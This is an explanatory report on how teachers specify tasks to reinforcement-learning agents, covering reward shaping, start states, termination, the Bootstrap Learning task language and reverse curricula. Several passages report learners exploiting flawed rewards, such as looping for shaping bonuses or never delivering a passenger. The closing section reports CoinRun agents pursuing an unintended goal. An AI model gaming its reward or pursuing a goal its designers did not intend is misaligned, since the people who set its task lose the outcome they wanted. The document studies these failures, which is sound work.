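# How teachers specify tasks to reinforcement-learning agents: start states, reward functions, termination conditions and example traces

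## What is a task, to a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number in return, and over many attempts comes to favour the actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Go and StarCraft II and to control robots. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 2,000 reinforcement-learning publications and found that work built on large language models now forms one of the field's two main branches.

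Before a program can start practising, someone has to decide what it will practise. That person or team is the teacher, and the program is the learner (researchers mostly say "agent"). A teacher can supply four kinds of information: where attempts begin, what earns reward, when an attempt ends, and recorded examples of the task being done. What each kind can convey depends on how a task is defined mathematically, which we can show with a very small world.

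### The loop

A gridworld is a toy world made of square cells. In one example, the floor is a four-by-four grid, with a small robot in the south-west corner, a charging dock in the north-east corner and an open stairwell in the south-east corner.

At each time step the learner observes the current state, which here is the cell the robot occupies, and picks an action: north, south, east or west. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. Suppose the reward is 1 for entering the dock and 0 otherwise.

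A policy is a rule that gives the learner's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Go north until you reach the wall, then go east" is a policy for this floor. Learning means changing the policy based on experience. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a start state until the attempt ends. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also counts a conversation with a chatbot as an episode, with a length that depends on both the user and the chatbot.

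In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto count anything the learner cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, even though they are part of the robot's body. It also includes the computation of reward, even if that runs on a chip inside the robot. The reward computation defines the task, so a learner that could rewrite it at will would no longer have a task.

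### Return and discounting

What the learner tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, and usually a discounted sum:

$$G_0 = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of each later reward. With γ = 0.9, a robot that takes the shortest route to the dock, six moves, earns a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59, while one that wastes two moves earns 0.9⁷, about 0.48.

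According to Murphy, the discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction could go on forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also interpret γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, with a 1 − γ chance of stopping. At γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, the learner in effect plans about two seconds ahead.

The choice of γ is part of the task, though it looks like a technical setting. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and readers must explain why it doesn't get better at escaping. The return is exactly 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the task description doesn't include the designer's preference for a quick escape. Either a discount below 1 or a reward of −1 per step would fix this.

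### The Markov decision process

The standard formal model of this setup is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, usually a discount factor, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Every transition is certain on the dry floor, but on a wet floor "north" might move the robot north with probability 0.9 and leave it in place with probability 0.1.

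"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, not on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot had to fetch a key before docking, its cell alone would no longer be enough, and the designer would have to add to the state whether the robot holds the key.

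A policy's value in a state is the return it can expect from there. The learner's whole objective is then to find the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over the places where episodes begin:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\left[ V_\pi(s_0) \right]$$

Here π is a policy, V is its value, and ρ₀ is the start-state distribution, which gives the probability that an episode begins in each state. Suppose half of all episodes begin in the south-west corner and half in the cell just west of the dock. A policy that always takes a shortest route scores ½ × 0.59 + ½ × 1, about 0.80. A policy that docks from the cell just west of the dock but wanders in circles everywhere else scores 0.5. If every episode began in that cell, both policies would score 1, and the objective would not distinguish them even though only the first can reach the dock from elsewhere.

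### The environment and the task set in it

An MDP describes both the world and what someone wants the agent to do in it, and a teacher has good reason to keep the two separate. The floor plan, the walls and the effect of "north" stay the same whether or not anyone wants the robot to reach the dock. Luo and colleagues define the environment as the states, the actions and the transition function, and the task as the reward function, the start-state distribution, the discount factor and the horizon or termination condition. One maze can then be used for many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. The same task can also be set in different environments, as when a robot has to grasp the same cup under different friction.

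*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) instead lists the start-state distribution as part of the environment, next to the transition probabilities. That makes sense if the teacher can't choose where attempts begin, as with a robot that has to work from wherever it was last switched off. But a teacher who runs a simulator can usually put the robot in any cell without changing the floor plan, so treating start states as part of the task is more useful for studying what a teacher can communicate.

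The most thorough version of the split comes from White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*. White's environment is again states, actions and transition probabilities. A task on top of it has four parts:

- a set of policies under consideration, which may be every policy the learner can represent or, if the aim is only to predict how one policy will fare, that policy alone;
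- a reward function over transitions, where a transition is a state, an action and the state that follows;
- a discount that can differ from one transition to the next, written γ(s, a, s′);
- an interest function, which assigns each state a number from 0 upwards for how much performance there matters.

In the same office, for example, one learner's goal can be the kitchen and another's the conference room.

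In the ordinary return, the reward at step k is weighted by γ raised to the power k − 1. White's version lets the discount vary between transitions and weights each reward by the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. A single discount of 0 therefore gives every later reward a weight of 0, which ends the episode. White's example is a corridor of three cells in which each step earns a reward of −1. The discount is 1 except when the learner moves right out of the third cell, which takes it back to the first with a discount of 0. A learner that walks straight through collects three rewards of −1 before the later rewards lose their weight, so its return is −3 even though it never stops walking. The older textbook method gets the same return by adding an imaginary "absorbing" state, which the learner enters at the end and where it collects rewards of 0 forever. White's method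 leaves the states unchanged and defines the end of an episode entirely within the task.

The zero discount needs to be attached to a transition rather than a state. If arriving in the first cell always carried a discount of 0, stepping back into it from the middle cell would also cut off all later rewards, for a total penalty of 1, while going on to the proper exit would bring a penalty of 2. The learner would therefore do better to step back. In White's taxi simulation, a zero misplaced in this way made the taxi stay near the pick-up point with its passenger and never make the delivery.

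Start states fit White's scheme less neatly. The jump back to the first cell is part of the transition probabilities, so it belongs to the environment. The interest function provides some of the same information as a start-state distribution. White shows this with options, which are reusable pieces of behaviour, each with a set of states where it may begin and a probability of stopping in each state. When an option is recast as a task, its starting set becomes the states with interest 1, and its stopping probability becomes one minus the discount. The scheme has no place for recorded examples.

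### The four channels

On the sixteen-cell floor, the four kinds of information look like this.

- Start states: every episode begins in the south-west corner. Alternatively, each begins in a cell drawn at random from the fourteen that are neither dock nor stairwell.
- Reward: entering the dock earns 1, and every other move earns 0.
- Termination conditions: the episode ends when the robot enters the dock or falls down the stairwell, and after that there is nothing more to earn.
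- Traces: a recording of one run, cell by cell and move by move, in which the robot goes north three times and then east three times.

A teacher may stop every episode after fifty moves just to start the next one. *Gymnasium*, a widely used software library for reinforcement learning (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination. No rewards can follow termination, so the learner should count the value of what follows as 0. A truncated episode could have continued, so the learner should estimate the rewards it would still have collected. Confusing the two changes the task, since how an episode ends affects how the learner behaves well before the end.

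Three of the four channels are built into everyday software. In Gymnasium's functional interface, a programmer writes one function that generates the initial state, one that computes the reward and one that tests whether a state is terminal. Transitions and observations have their own functions. Towers and colleagues note that the terminal test has no counterpart in the classical formalism and is included for practical reasons. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a much newer library, still returns separate flags for termination and truncation at every step.

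*dm_control* (2020), a toolkit for simulated bodies, has an explicit Task object. Its tutorial builds a task in which a four-legged creature has to press a button on the floor. The task places the button at a random distance between 0.5 and 0.75, and the reward is the fraction of each step during which the force on the button stays between 5 and 10. Example traces are stored separately from the task. Gymnasium's companion project Minari, for instance, stores recorded runs as datasets, and the programmer decides what a learner does with them.

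### Specification and guidance

Some of what a teacher supplies defines success, and the rest only helps the learner reach it. If docking gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any, a learner that begins by moving at random may take a long time to see a reward, and a teacher will be tempted to add smaller rewards as encouragement. But the learner can't distinguish these from the reward that defines the goal. Suppose the teacher adds 0.5 for every entry into the cell just west of the dock. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a robot in that cell gets 1 by docking at once but about 2.4 by stepping out and back in forever, so it does better by never docking.

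Sutton and Barto conclude from cases like this that a chess program should earn reward for winning and never for taking pieces, because reward is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Advice about how to achieve it belongs in the learner's initial policy or initial value estimates. Jothimurugan and colleagues similarly complain that reward design in practice mixes two jobs, stating the task and making it easier to learn.

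The two can safely share the reward channel if the added reward is built from a "potential" φ, a number the teacher gives to every state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose φ is minus the number of moves to the dock, and 0 in the two cells where episodes end. From the south-west corner, a step in the right direction earns 0.9 × (−5) + 6 = 1.5, against 0.6 for bumping into the wall, so the learner gets useful feedback from its first move. Over a whole episode, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the starting term. Every policy's return from that corner therefore rises by the same 6, and the ranking of policies cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from rescaling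 the rewards, no other kind of addition is safe in every environment.

Potential-based shaping is pure guidance, and the same guidance can be given without adding any rewards. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner whose initial value estimates come from φ makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives the extra rewards. Sutton and Barto wanted such advice to go in those initial estimates. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses potential-based shaping to speed up learning without opening a second gap between the reward and the designer's intent. The classical guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that in current systems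 the guidance often changes during training, and asks under what conditions the guarantee still holds.

Like rewards, start states and example traces can either specify the task or guide learning. A teacher may start some practice episodes beside the dock only to give the learner some early success, while caring only about runs from the far corner. Traces are the most ambiguous. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) lists three reasons for showing a robot how to do something: to spare it slow exploration, to communicate how the user would like the job done, and to convey a concept that is hard to write down formally, such as a good tennis swing. The first is guidance and the other two are specification. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also covers both uses when it refers to demonstrations that "accelerate or completely train" a robot.

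A recorded demonstration can either help the learner find a solution or define part of the task. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), a survey, describes one method that turns a state's similarity to the demonstration into a potential of the kind Ng, Harada and Russell allow, and others that directly reward the learner for staying close to the recorded motion. Given the trace of three moves north and three east, the first method gives the robot a head start but leaves it free to settle on any other six-move route, since all of them earn the same. Under the other methods, a robot that reaches the dock just as fast by a different route earns less reward. The recording is the same either way, so the teacher has to specify separately whether the route is part of the task or only a way to reach the dock.

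## How did one early language let a teacher describe a complete task?

In most reinforcement-learning research, a programmer builds each task by hand and then launches a learner on it. Fasel, Quinlan and Stone (2008), in *A General Purpose Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*, proposed a set of commands with which a teacher could give a new task to a learner that was already running. They revised the commands the next year in a symposium paper, *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning*. In both abstracts they list start states, reward functions, termination conditions and "successful execution traces" among the things a teacher can communicate. That list would cover all four channels in this report, and the language has few enough commands to check each one against it.

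### The electronic student

The language was part of Bootstrapped Learning, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Oblinger's (2006) slides introducing the programme, *Bootstrapped Learning*, described most machine learning as a way to model problems that nobody fully understands. The programme's "electronic student" would instead learn from a teacher who already had all the relevant abilities, through the methods people use to teach each other, such as explanation, demonstration, worked examples and feedback.

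In Oblinger's main example, an intelligence officer suspects that someone is moving bomb materials from truck to truck, and wants a fleet of drones to watch for it. The officer teaches this in eight lessons. Early lessons cover how long to hover at a point and which end of a truck is its rear. Later lessons use those concepts to teach that a transfer involves two trucks parked with their rears close together, and that a drone gets a good picture of the cargo by hovering behind the truck. Oblinger called such a sequence a ladder. Human students would take the same lessons, and the machine's score would be its improvement on the final problems divided by theirs.

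The military wanted to save time, because every change in a drone's mission meant sending it back to base for reprogramming and months of testing, according to Nextgov's *DARPA leads new AI research* (2007). The research institute SRI International had just won a $10 million contract to lead the programme's first 15 months. Roger Mailler, a computer scientist there, thought soldiers might have a usable system within ten years.

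In the actual lessons, teacher and student exchanged symbolic messages in a formal language instead of using real speech and gestures, as Beal, Robertson and Laddaga explain in *Curricula and Metrics to Investigate Human-Like Learning* (2009). The student also had to combine several kinds of learning. Fasel, Quinlan and Stone worked on the skills that a student learns by practice, where each action affects what it can do next.

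### Moving the experiment program into the learner

Reinforcement-learning software traditionally consists of an environment, a learning agent and an experiment program. The experiment program runs the control loop, which starts the episodes, steps the agent through them and records the results. Researchers launch this program by hand and usually write a new one for each experiment.

This arrangement doesn't suit a student who is supposed to take one lesson after another. Fasel and colleagues compare the student's situation to long-division homework. A pupil has to learn the procedure, but she also has to know which problems to work on, how to check her answers and when she has done enough. In the traditional setup, the experiment program handles those last three things for the learner.

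They therefore moved the experiment program inside the student, as a component called the Trainer. At the start of an episode, the Trainer brings the learning agent and the environment to the start state the teacher requested. In a simulator it may be able to move the agent there instantly, while a physical robot may have to walk. During the episode, it checks the teacher's termination conditions and adds the teacher's rewards to any the environment already gives. When the episode ends, it calls the reward function once more and then carries out the teacher's instruction for that point, usually a restart. It also controls when the agent starts and stops practising a given task.

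The learning agent remains a separate component within the student, so the reward computation is still outside its control, as Sutton and Barto require.

### The commands

The 2009 paper lists fourteen commands, which fall into groups as follows.

| What the teacher supplies | Commands |
|---|---|
| Start states | `BeginEpisode`, `OnEpisodeEnd` |
| Reward | `StepReward` |
| Termination conditions | `AddTerminationCondition` |
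| Advice | `AdviseAction`, `AddAdvicePolicy` |
| Use of existing policies | `SourcePolicy`, `WrapperPolicy` |
| What the learner observes and can do | `AddToStateSpace`, `StateSpaceDefine`, `AddToActionSpace` |
| Setting up and starting | `BeginTaskDescription`, `Environment`, `StartLearning` |

`BeginEpisode` takes either one world state or a function that draws a state at random. `OnEpisodeEnd` determines how the next attempt begins, for example from the beginning or from another point. `AddTerminationCondition` takes a true-or-false test, which the Trainer runs after every time step. A teacher can add several tests, and the episode ends when any one of them is true.

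`StepReward` takes the reward function. Its counterpart in the 2008 report, `EpisodeReward`, gave a reward only when an episode ended, so the revision let a teacher reward progress along the way. In 2008 the teacher also had to name the learning algorithm at the start of each lesson. By 2009 the system selected the algorithm automatically, based on whether the task's states were discrete or continuous, so the teacher had less to specify beyond the task itself.

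With `AdviseAction`, the teacher recommends an action for certain situations, such as holding the ball when the nearest opponent is more than 50 metres away. This advice would hardly ever apply on the soccer lesson's field, a 25-metre square with a diagonal of about 35 metres. `AddAdvicePolicy` supplies a whole policy as advice. In both cases, the effect of the advice depends on the learning algorithm. Fasel and colleagues warn in the 2008 report that SARSA, a standard algorithm, would ignore the advice.

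### The gridworld and blocks lessons

The gridworld lesson is thirteen commands long. Each episode begins at a random place in a shaded region, and the learner has to reach a star. It can move one cell up, right, down or left, and it observes its two coordinates. The episode ends at the star. The reward is the number of steps since the episode began, so the lesson as written gives a higher reward for a longer trip. Fasel and colleagues use the lesson only as an illustration and don't report training a learner on it. They suggest that once the learner has mastered the task, a teacher could use the learned policy as a single action in a later lesson, such as reaching the upper left corner.

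Fasel and colleagues did run a layered lesson of this kind with toy blocks. The learner had to stack three blocks, A, B and C, in a set order. Earlier lessons had already taught it to recognise that one thing is on another and to move a block. Each block could go on the table or on either of the other two, which gave nine possible moves and nine facts to observe. Every episode began with the blocks arranged at random and ended when the correct stack was built. The reward was 100 for the correct stack and 0 otherwise. For this task the system chose R-Max, an algorithm designed to try actions it hasn't yet taken. After several episodes the learner had an effective policy, and the researchers describe the results as comparable to those of an ordinary implementation.

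They then added one command that gave the learner a tenth action, an option that ran a complete stacking policy from an earlier lesson. That policy worked only when all three blocks began on the table. The learner found a good policy faster with this option because it no longer had to relearn the whole sequence from the table upwards.

But the extra action also enlarged the set of choices to explore, and the learner sometimes took apart a half-built stack just to use the old skill. The lesson did little to discourage this, because the right stack earned a reward of 100 however the learner got there, and there was no penalty for moves. Only a discount factor could have made the detour less rewarding, and the language has no command for setting one.

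### Keepaway

The most demanding lesson came from RoboCup, a robot soccer competition with a simulated league. In keepaway, a team of keepers tries to keep the ball inside a small area while a team of takers tries to win it. The simulator gives each player noisy readings, such as the ball being 8.2 metres straight ahead, and accepts low-level actions, such as dashing with a power from 0 to 100 or turning by a given angle. Each player sees only part of the field, and its movements are imprecise.

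In Fasel and colleagues' task, three keepers play against two takers, and the student learns only what a keeper should do when it has the ball. At all other times, the keeper follows an existing policy of either running to the ball or getting open for a pass. The teacher specifies this in one line with `WrapperPolicy`, which switches the student to the policy it is learning whenever it can kick the ball. The student then either holds the ball or passes to one of the other two keepers.

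The learner bases that choice on the 13 state variables that researchers had commonly used for keepaway. Five are the players' distances from the centre of the area, and four are the distances from the keeper with the ball to each of the other players. The last four describe how well the takers cover each possible receiver. For each receiver, they are the distance to the nearest taker and the smallest angle between the line of the pass and the line to a taker.

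An episode ends when a taker has the ball or the ball goes out of bounds. The reward is the time since the keeper's previous decision, so over an episode it adds up to roughly the time the team keeps possession after that keeper first gets the ball. The learner used Q-learning, with a neural network to estimate the return from each action in each state.

The teacher also supplied a hand-coded ball-handling policy as advice. At first this policy made every decision, but its share shrank exponentially and reached zero after 30 games. The learner also got a bonus of 10 at each step if its action matched the advice, and a penalty of 10 if it didn't.

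The keepers soon averaged about 15 seconds of possession per game, which matched the hand-coded policy, and eventually averaged up to 25 seconds. According to Fasel and colleagues, that was among the best averages reported for standard keepaway. Progress was uneven because each keeper learned separately and updated its policy in batches, so every update changed the game for the other two.

The bonus was large compared with the reward for the task itself. If the clock counts seconds, a keeper earns at most 25 for possession in a 25-second game, less than it would get for agreeing with the advice three times. The bonus also isn't built from a potential, so Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee doesn't apply, and the bonus could in principle change which policy is best. Fasel and colleagues say when the hand-coded policy stopped making decisions, but not whether the bonus ever stopped. Still, keepers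 that always agreed with the hand-coded policy would have averaged 15 seconds, as it did, so the trained keepers must have learned to depart from it. One possible reason is that longer games bring more bonuses. A keeper that disagrees once earns 20 less than if it had agreed, but it makes that up if the game then lasts long enough for two more decisions that agree.

The 25 seconds are therefore better evidence for the learning algorithm and its advice than for the language. Fasel and colleagues judged the language by whether a student with no prior knowledge of a task could begin learning it from the teacher's description alone. The 2008 report has better evidence on that. Stone, Sutton and Kuhlmann had earlier studied keepaway on fields of different sizes, with more players and with different state variables. For each variation, they had to change the players' code, recompile it and restart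 the simulator. Fasel and colleagues repeated those experiments by giving new instructions to a single running student.

### How much the teacher still has to supply

The three lessons spend surprisingly few commands on the four channels.

| Purpose of the commands | Gridworld | Blocks | Keepaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, reward, termination and restart | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Advice | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What the learner observes | 2 | 9 | 15 |
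| What the learner can do | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| When to use an existing policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Setting up and starting | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 25 | 27 |

In keepaway, more than half of the commands tell the learner what to look at. Even these are short only because they name functions that already exist. The keepaway lesson assumes seven actions, such as getting open for a pass, and nine other functions, such as a test for whether the ball is out of bounds. The learner must have learned each of these in an earlier lesson, or a programmer must have built it in. Fasel and colleagues concede that setting up the first task in a new environment takes about as much work as the traditional method, so the savings begin with the second task.

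They also point out that some of these functions, including the out-of-bounds test, need a different kind of teaching, which their language doesn't cover. Beal and colleagues drafted a series of lessons on the out-of-bounds concept for a planned competition between electronic students. The most detailed version gives the student 50 random locations, about half of them out of bounds. In the briefest, the teacher only points at the boundary line, and the student has to infer that play is legal inside it. A teacher would need to give a lesson like these before the keepaway lesson could specify when a game ends.

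Fasel and colleagues hoped that a soccer expert who knew nothing about reinforcement learning could eventually give the whole lesson in ordinary English. In one of their sample sentences, the teacher tells the student to base its decision partly on the players' distances from the centre of the field. Those distances make up five of the 13 state variables. The expert would also have to think of the other eight, including the angles, and good players may never have put such things into words.

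### The missing traces

None of the fourteen commands accepts a recorded run as input, but in the 2009 paper Fasel and colleagues describe how a student could have learned from demonstration. If the environment had an interface that let a person steer the player, they write, the teacher could have named "RemoteControl" as the source of advice. They didn't build this. The command they give for it, `AddAdviceActions`, isn't in their list, though it appears in the keepaway lesson and seems to be another name for `AddAdvicePolicy`.

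Live steering would also differ from a trace because a person at the controls, like a hand-coded policy, can respond to whatever situation the learner gets into. A trace covers only the states that came up in one run, so the learner has to work out what to do in any other state.

Fasel and colleagues make the same promise in the abstract of the 2008 report, but its commands don't accept traces either, and it doesn't mention remote control. In the conclusions of both papers, they accurately describe the language as specifying tasks through start states, reward functions and termination conditions. They describe the commands only informally and leave a full formal specification for elsewhere.

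The language has no command for the discount factor or for truncation, so a teacher who wants to cut off long attempts has to enter the time limit as a termination condition.

### What became of the language and the programme

Fasel, Quinlan and Stone (2009) also presented the language in a two-page paper at an autonomous agents conference in Budapest. They planned to add a translator from ordinary English and lessons for flying a drone.

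The programme didn't last much longer. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) records spending of about 9.1 million dollars in fiscal 2009 and a single system that teachers could instruct in three domains. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) describes the programme in the past tense and lists 7.65 million dollars for fiscal 2010 and nothing after that. It also reports a final success in a "surprise" domain that the system's developers had known nothing about. The budget gives no scores for this test, so it's hard to tell how close the student came to the human learners Oblinger had wanted to compare it with.

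Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) wanted to study how people would teach an electronic student. They wrote in *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* that the kind of student they needed "does not yet exist", so they had a hidden person play the part. Their teaching interface supported demonstrations by letting a teacher mark a sequence of commands as a good or bad example of a procedure. Fasel, who had moved to the University of Arizona, was a co-author. *Towards Evaluating Human-Instructable Software Agents*, by Grant, DeAngelis and colleagues (2011), reported three years of case studies with human subjects.

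*Interactive Task Learning* (Laird, Gluck and colleagues, 2017) returned to the larger aim with a research agenda for machines that learn what a task is from a human instructor. Laird and colleagues complain that most research on learning takes the goal and the legal actions as given and studies only how to perform well. They don't expect reinforcement learning to be the core method, because an instructor will want the machine to learn something from every exchange, though practice can improve its performance afterwards.

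The paper illustrates the problem with two chess programs. One plays on a physical board and must itself determine which moves are legal and when the game is over. The other plays in a simulator that lists the legal moves and detects the end of the game. The second program may learn to play well, but it will never learn the rules well enough to explain them. Similarly, the blocks learner could master its task without learning what counts as a stack, because the Trainer used a ready-made test to detect when the right stack was standing.

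## What does the choice of start states tell the learner?

In Fasel and colleagues' language, a teacher sets the start states with a single command. This choice determines how much each situation counts in the learner's objective. It also determines much of what the learner experiences, because the learner only finds out about states it can reach from a start state.

### Weighting the situations

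Suppose every episode begins in state A or state B and lasts for one action, x or y. From A, x earns 10 and y earns 4. From B, x earns 0 and y earns 6. The learner can't tell A from B, so it has to use the same action in both.

| Policy | Return from A | Return from B | Average with 90% of starts at A | Average with 30% of starts at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 10 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Always y | 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
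| x from A, y from B | 10 | 6 | 9.6 | 7.2 |

When 90% of starts are at A, the learner does better with x, which averages 9 compared with 4.2 for y. When only 30% are at A, it does better with y, which averages 5.4 compared with 3 for x. At 50%, both actions average 5. The environment and the rewards are the same in all three cases, so a teacher who specified only those would not have determined which action is best.

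The learner in the last row can tell A from B, so it takes x from A and y from B, which is best whatever the mix. The same holds for Markov decision processes in general. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, cite the well-known result that some policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. If the learner can represent that policy, and every state gets some weight, changing the weights doesn't change which policy is best.

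Real learners often don't meet these conditions. Two different states can look the same to a robot's sensors, and changing a neural network's behaviour in one state usually changes it in similar states too. Kakade and Langford warn that when the learner can only choose from a restricted class of policies, the best policy in that class for one start distribution may perform badly under another.

### Getting the learner to the states that matter

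Kakade and Langford illustrate the second job with a row of states that has the goal at its right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the learner left and one moves it right. A learner that starts at the left-hand end and acts at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, where n is the number of states. For 50 states that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ steps, or more than a century in a simulator running a million steps a second. Until then every reward is 0, so the rewards give the learner no basis for choosing between actions. If an episode began right next to the goal, the learner would have a one-in-three chance of reaching it on its first move.

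A learner can also start out visiting the right states and then stop. Another of their examples has only two states, and the learner at first spends 20% of its time in the second. As it gets better at earning reward in the first state, it stays there more, and its share of time in the second falls as low as one part in ten million. It then learns almost nothing about the second state, and its performance barely improves for a very long time.

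Kakade and Langford's remedy is a restart distribution, written μ. Practice episodes begin in states drawn from μ, while the teacher still judges the result by the original start distribution, D. They proved a limit on how far the learned policy π can fall short of the best policy π*:

$$\eta_D(\pi^*) - \eta_D(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{d_{\pi,\mu}(s)} \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

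Here η_D is the expected return from the teacher's own start states, rescaled by 1 − γ. The number ε is a ceiling on how much the learner could still gain, on average, by choosing better actions in the states it visits during practice. Each d term is a share of time, weighted toward earlier steps. The upper one is the share the best policy would spend in state s, and the lower one is the share the learner spends there during practice.

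The ratio measures the worst mismatch, at any state, between the share of time the best policy would spend there and the share of practice the learner spends there. If the best policy would spend 10% of its time in a doorway and the learner spends 0.1% of its practice there, the ratio is at least 100, and the guarantee is at least a hundred times weaker than with a perfect match. If the learner never practises in the doorway, there is no guarantee. The second inequality shows why spreading the starts out helps. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 states, μ(s) is 0.001 everywhere, so the last ratio can't exceed 1,000.

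A thousand is still a weak guarantee, and Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of which states a good policy tends to visit. Recorded traces are one source of such knowledge.

Restarts have a drawback when the learner can't choose separately in every state, because they also change the weight each state gets. Suppose 90% of episodes in the teacher's task begin at A, but the teacher starts only 30% of practice episodes there so that the learner sees more of B. A learner that can't tell A from B will settle on y and earn 4.2 on the teacher's task, when it could have earned 9. As a compromise, Kakade and Langford suggest drawing some practice starts from μ and the rest from D.

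### Starting beside the goal

Kakade and Langford offered no practical procedure for choosing μ beyond making it more uniform. For tasks with a clear goal, one option is to start the learner next to the goal and gradually move the start states away. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea back to "learning from easy missions", a method by Asada and colleagues. Florensa, Held and colleagues automated it in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method needs one example of a finished task, such as a ring at the bottom of a peg, and works as follows.

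1. From the finished state, take short runs of up to 50 random actions and collect the states along the way. Pick 200 of these as new starts.
2. Train the learner from the new starts, together with 100 starts from earlier rounds so that it doesn't forget them.
3. Keep the starts from which the learner succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. It has mastered the easier ones, and it gets too little reward from the harder ones to learn much.
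4. Take random actions from the starts that remain to find new ones a little further away, and train again.

The random actions ensure that every start is physically possible. Changing a robot arm's joint angles at random instead would often put the arm inside another object.

Florensa and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to get through a maze, as a moving point in one and as a four-legged robot in the other. In the other two, a seven-jointed arm had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg, or insert a key and turn it. The reward was 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and the researchers always measured success from the full range of starts.

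Learners that also practised from the full range succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. But in about 14% of the test starts the ring was already on the peg, and Florensa and colleagues found that the learner succeeded only from positions like these. It had never learned to lift the ring over the top of the peg. Learners trained with the reverse curriculum succeeded from a wide range of distant starts.

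The researchers also tried adding a penalty for distance from the goal. It made little difference on the ring task and considerably worsened learning on the key task, because a key can be close to its final position but still have to move a long way round to reach it. The curriculum left the reward unchanged, so it counts as guidance, although it starts from the finished state, which gives the learner information about the goal.

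Later researchers have chosen the starts in other ways. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) takes them from recorded traces. In *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues trained a teaching program, also by reinforcement learning, to pick the learner's start states, and rewarded it more when the learner improved. They tested versions of the teaching program in a gridworld called Four Rooms and scored each by the area under the learner's learning curve. The score was 26.5 when the teaching program observed a learned summary of the learner's behaviour, 24.6 when it observed a hand-designed summary, and 2.1 when it observed the raw parameters of the learner's neural network. The teaching program apparently needed a good measure of what the learner could already do in order to choose useful starts. Florensa and colleagues'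 band of 10% to 90% is a much simpler measure of the same thing.

### When the teacher can't reset the world

A reverse curriculum requires being able to put the learner in any state at the start of an episode. Random actions must also be able to lead from the goal back to every start, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as cooking an omelette.

Florensa and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions hold mainly in simulation. With a real arm, someone has to lift the ring off the peg between attempts or build a machine to do it, and starting with the arm halfway through a fast movement is harder still. Kakade and Langford note that assuming access to restarts is a much stronger assumption than assuming only a single run of experience without them.

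Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets*, call learning from a single uninterrupted run "the most realistic reinforcement learning setting". Their algorithms come close to the best possible average reward in this setting, but only in connected environments, where the learner can always recover from a mistake. Language-model agents are easier to reset, because a computer can exactly copy a prompt or the sealed software environment (a "container") in which an agent works.

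### The coin at the end of the level

The start states can leave the learner with the wrong goal even when it practises successfully and the reward function is correct. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The game generates levels automatically, so the start state includes the level's layout as well as the player's position.

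Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners on game levels that always had a coin at the right-hand end, with a reward of 10 for reaching it. They then moved the coin to random places. The learners still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when a learner keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that the teacher didn't intend.

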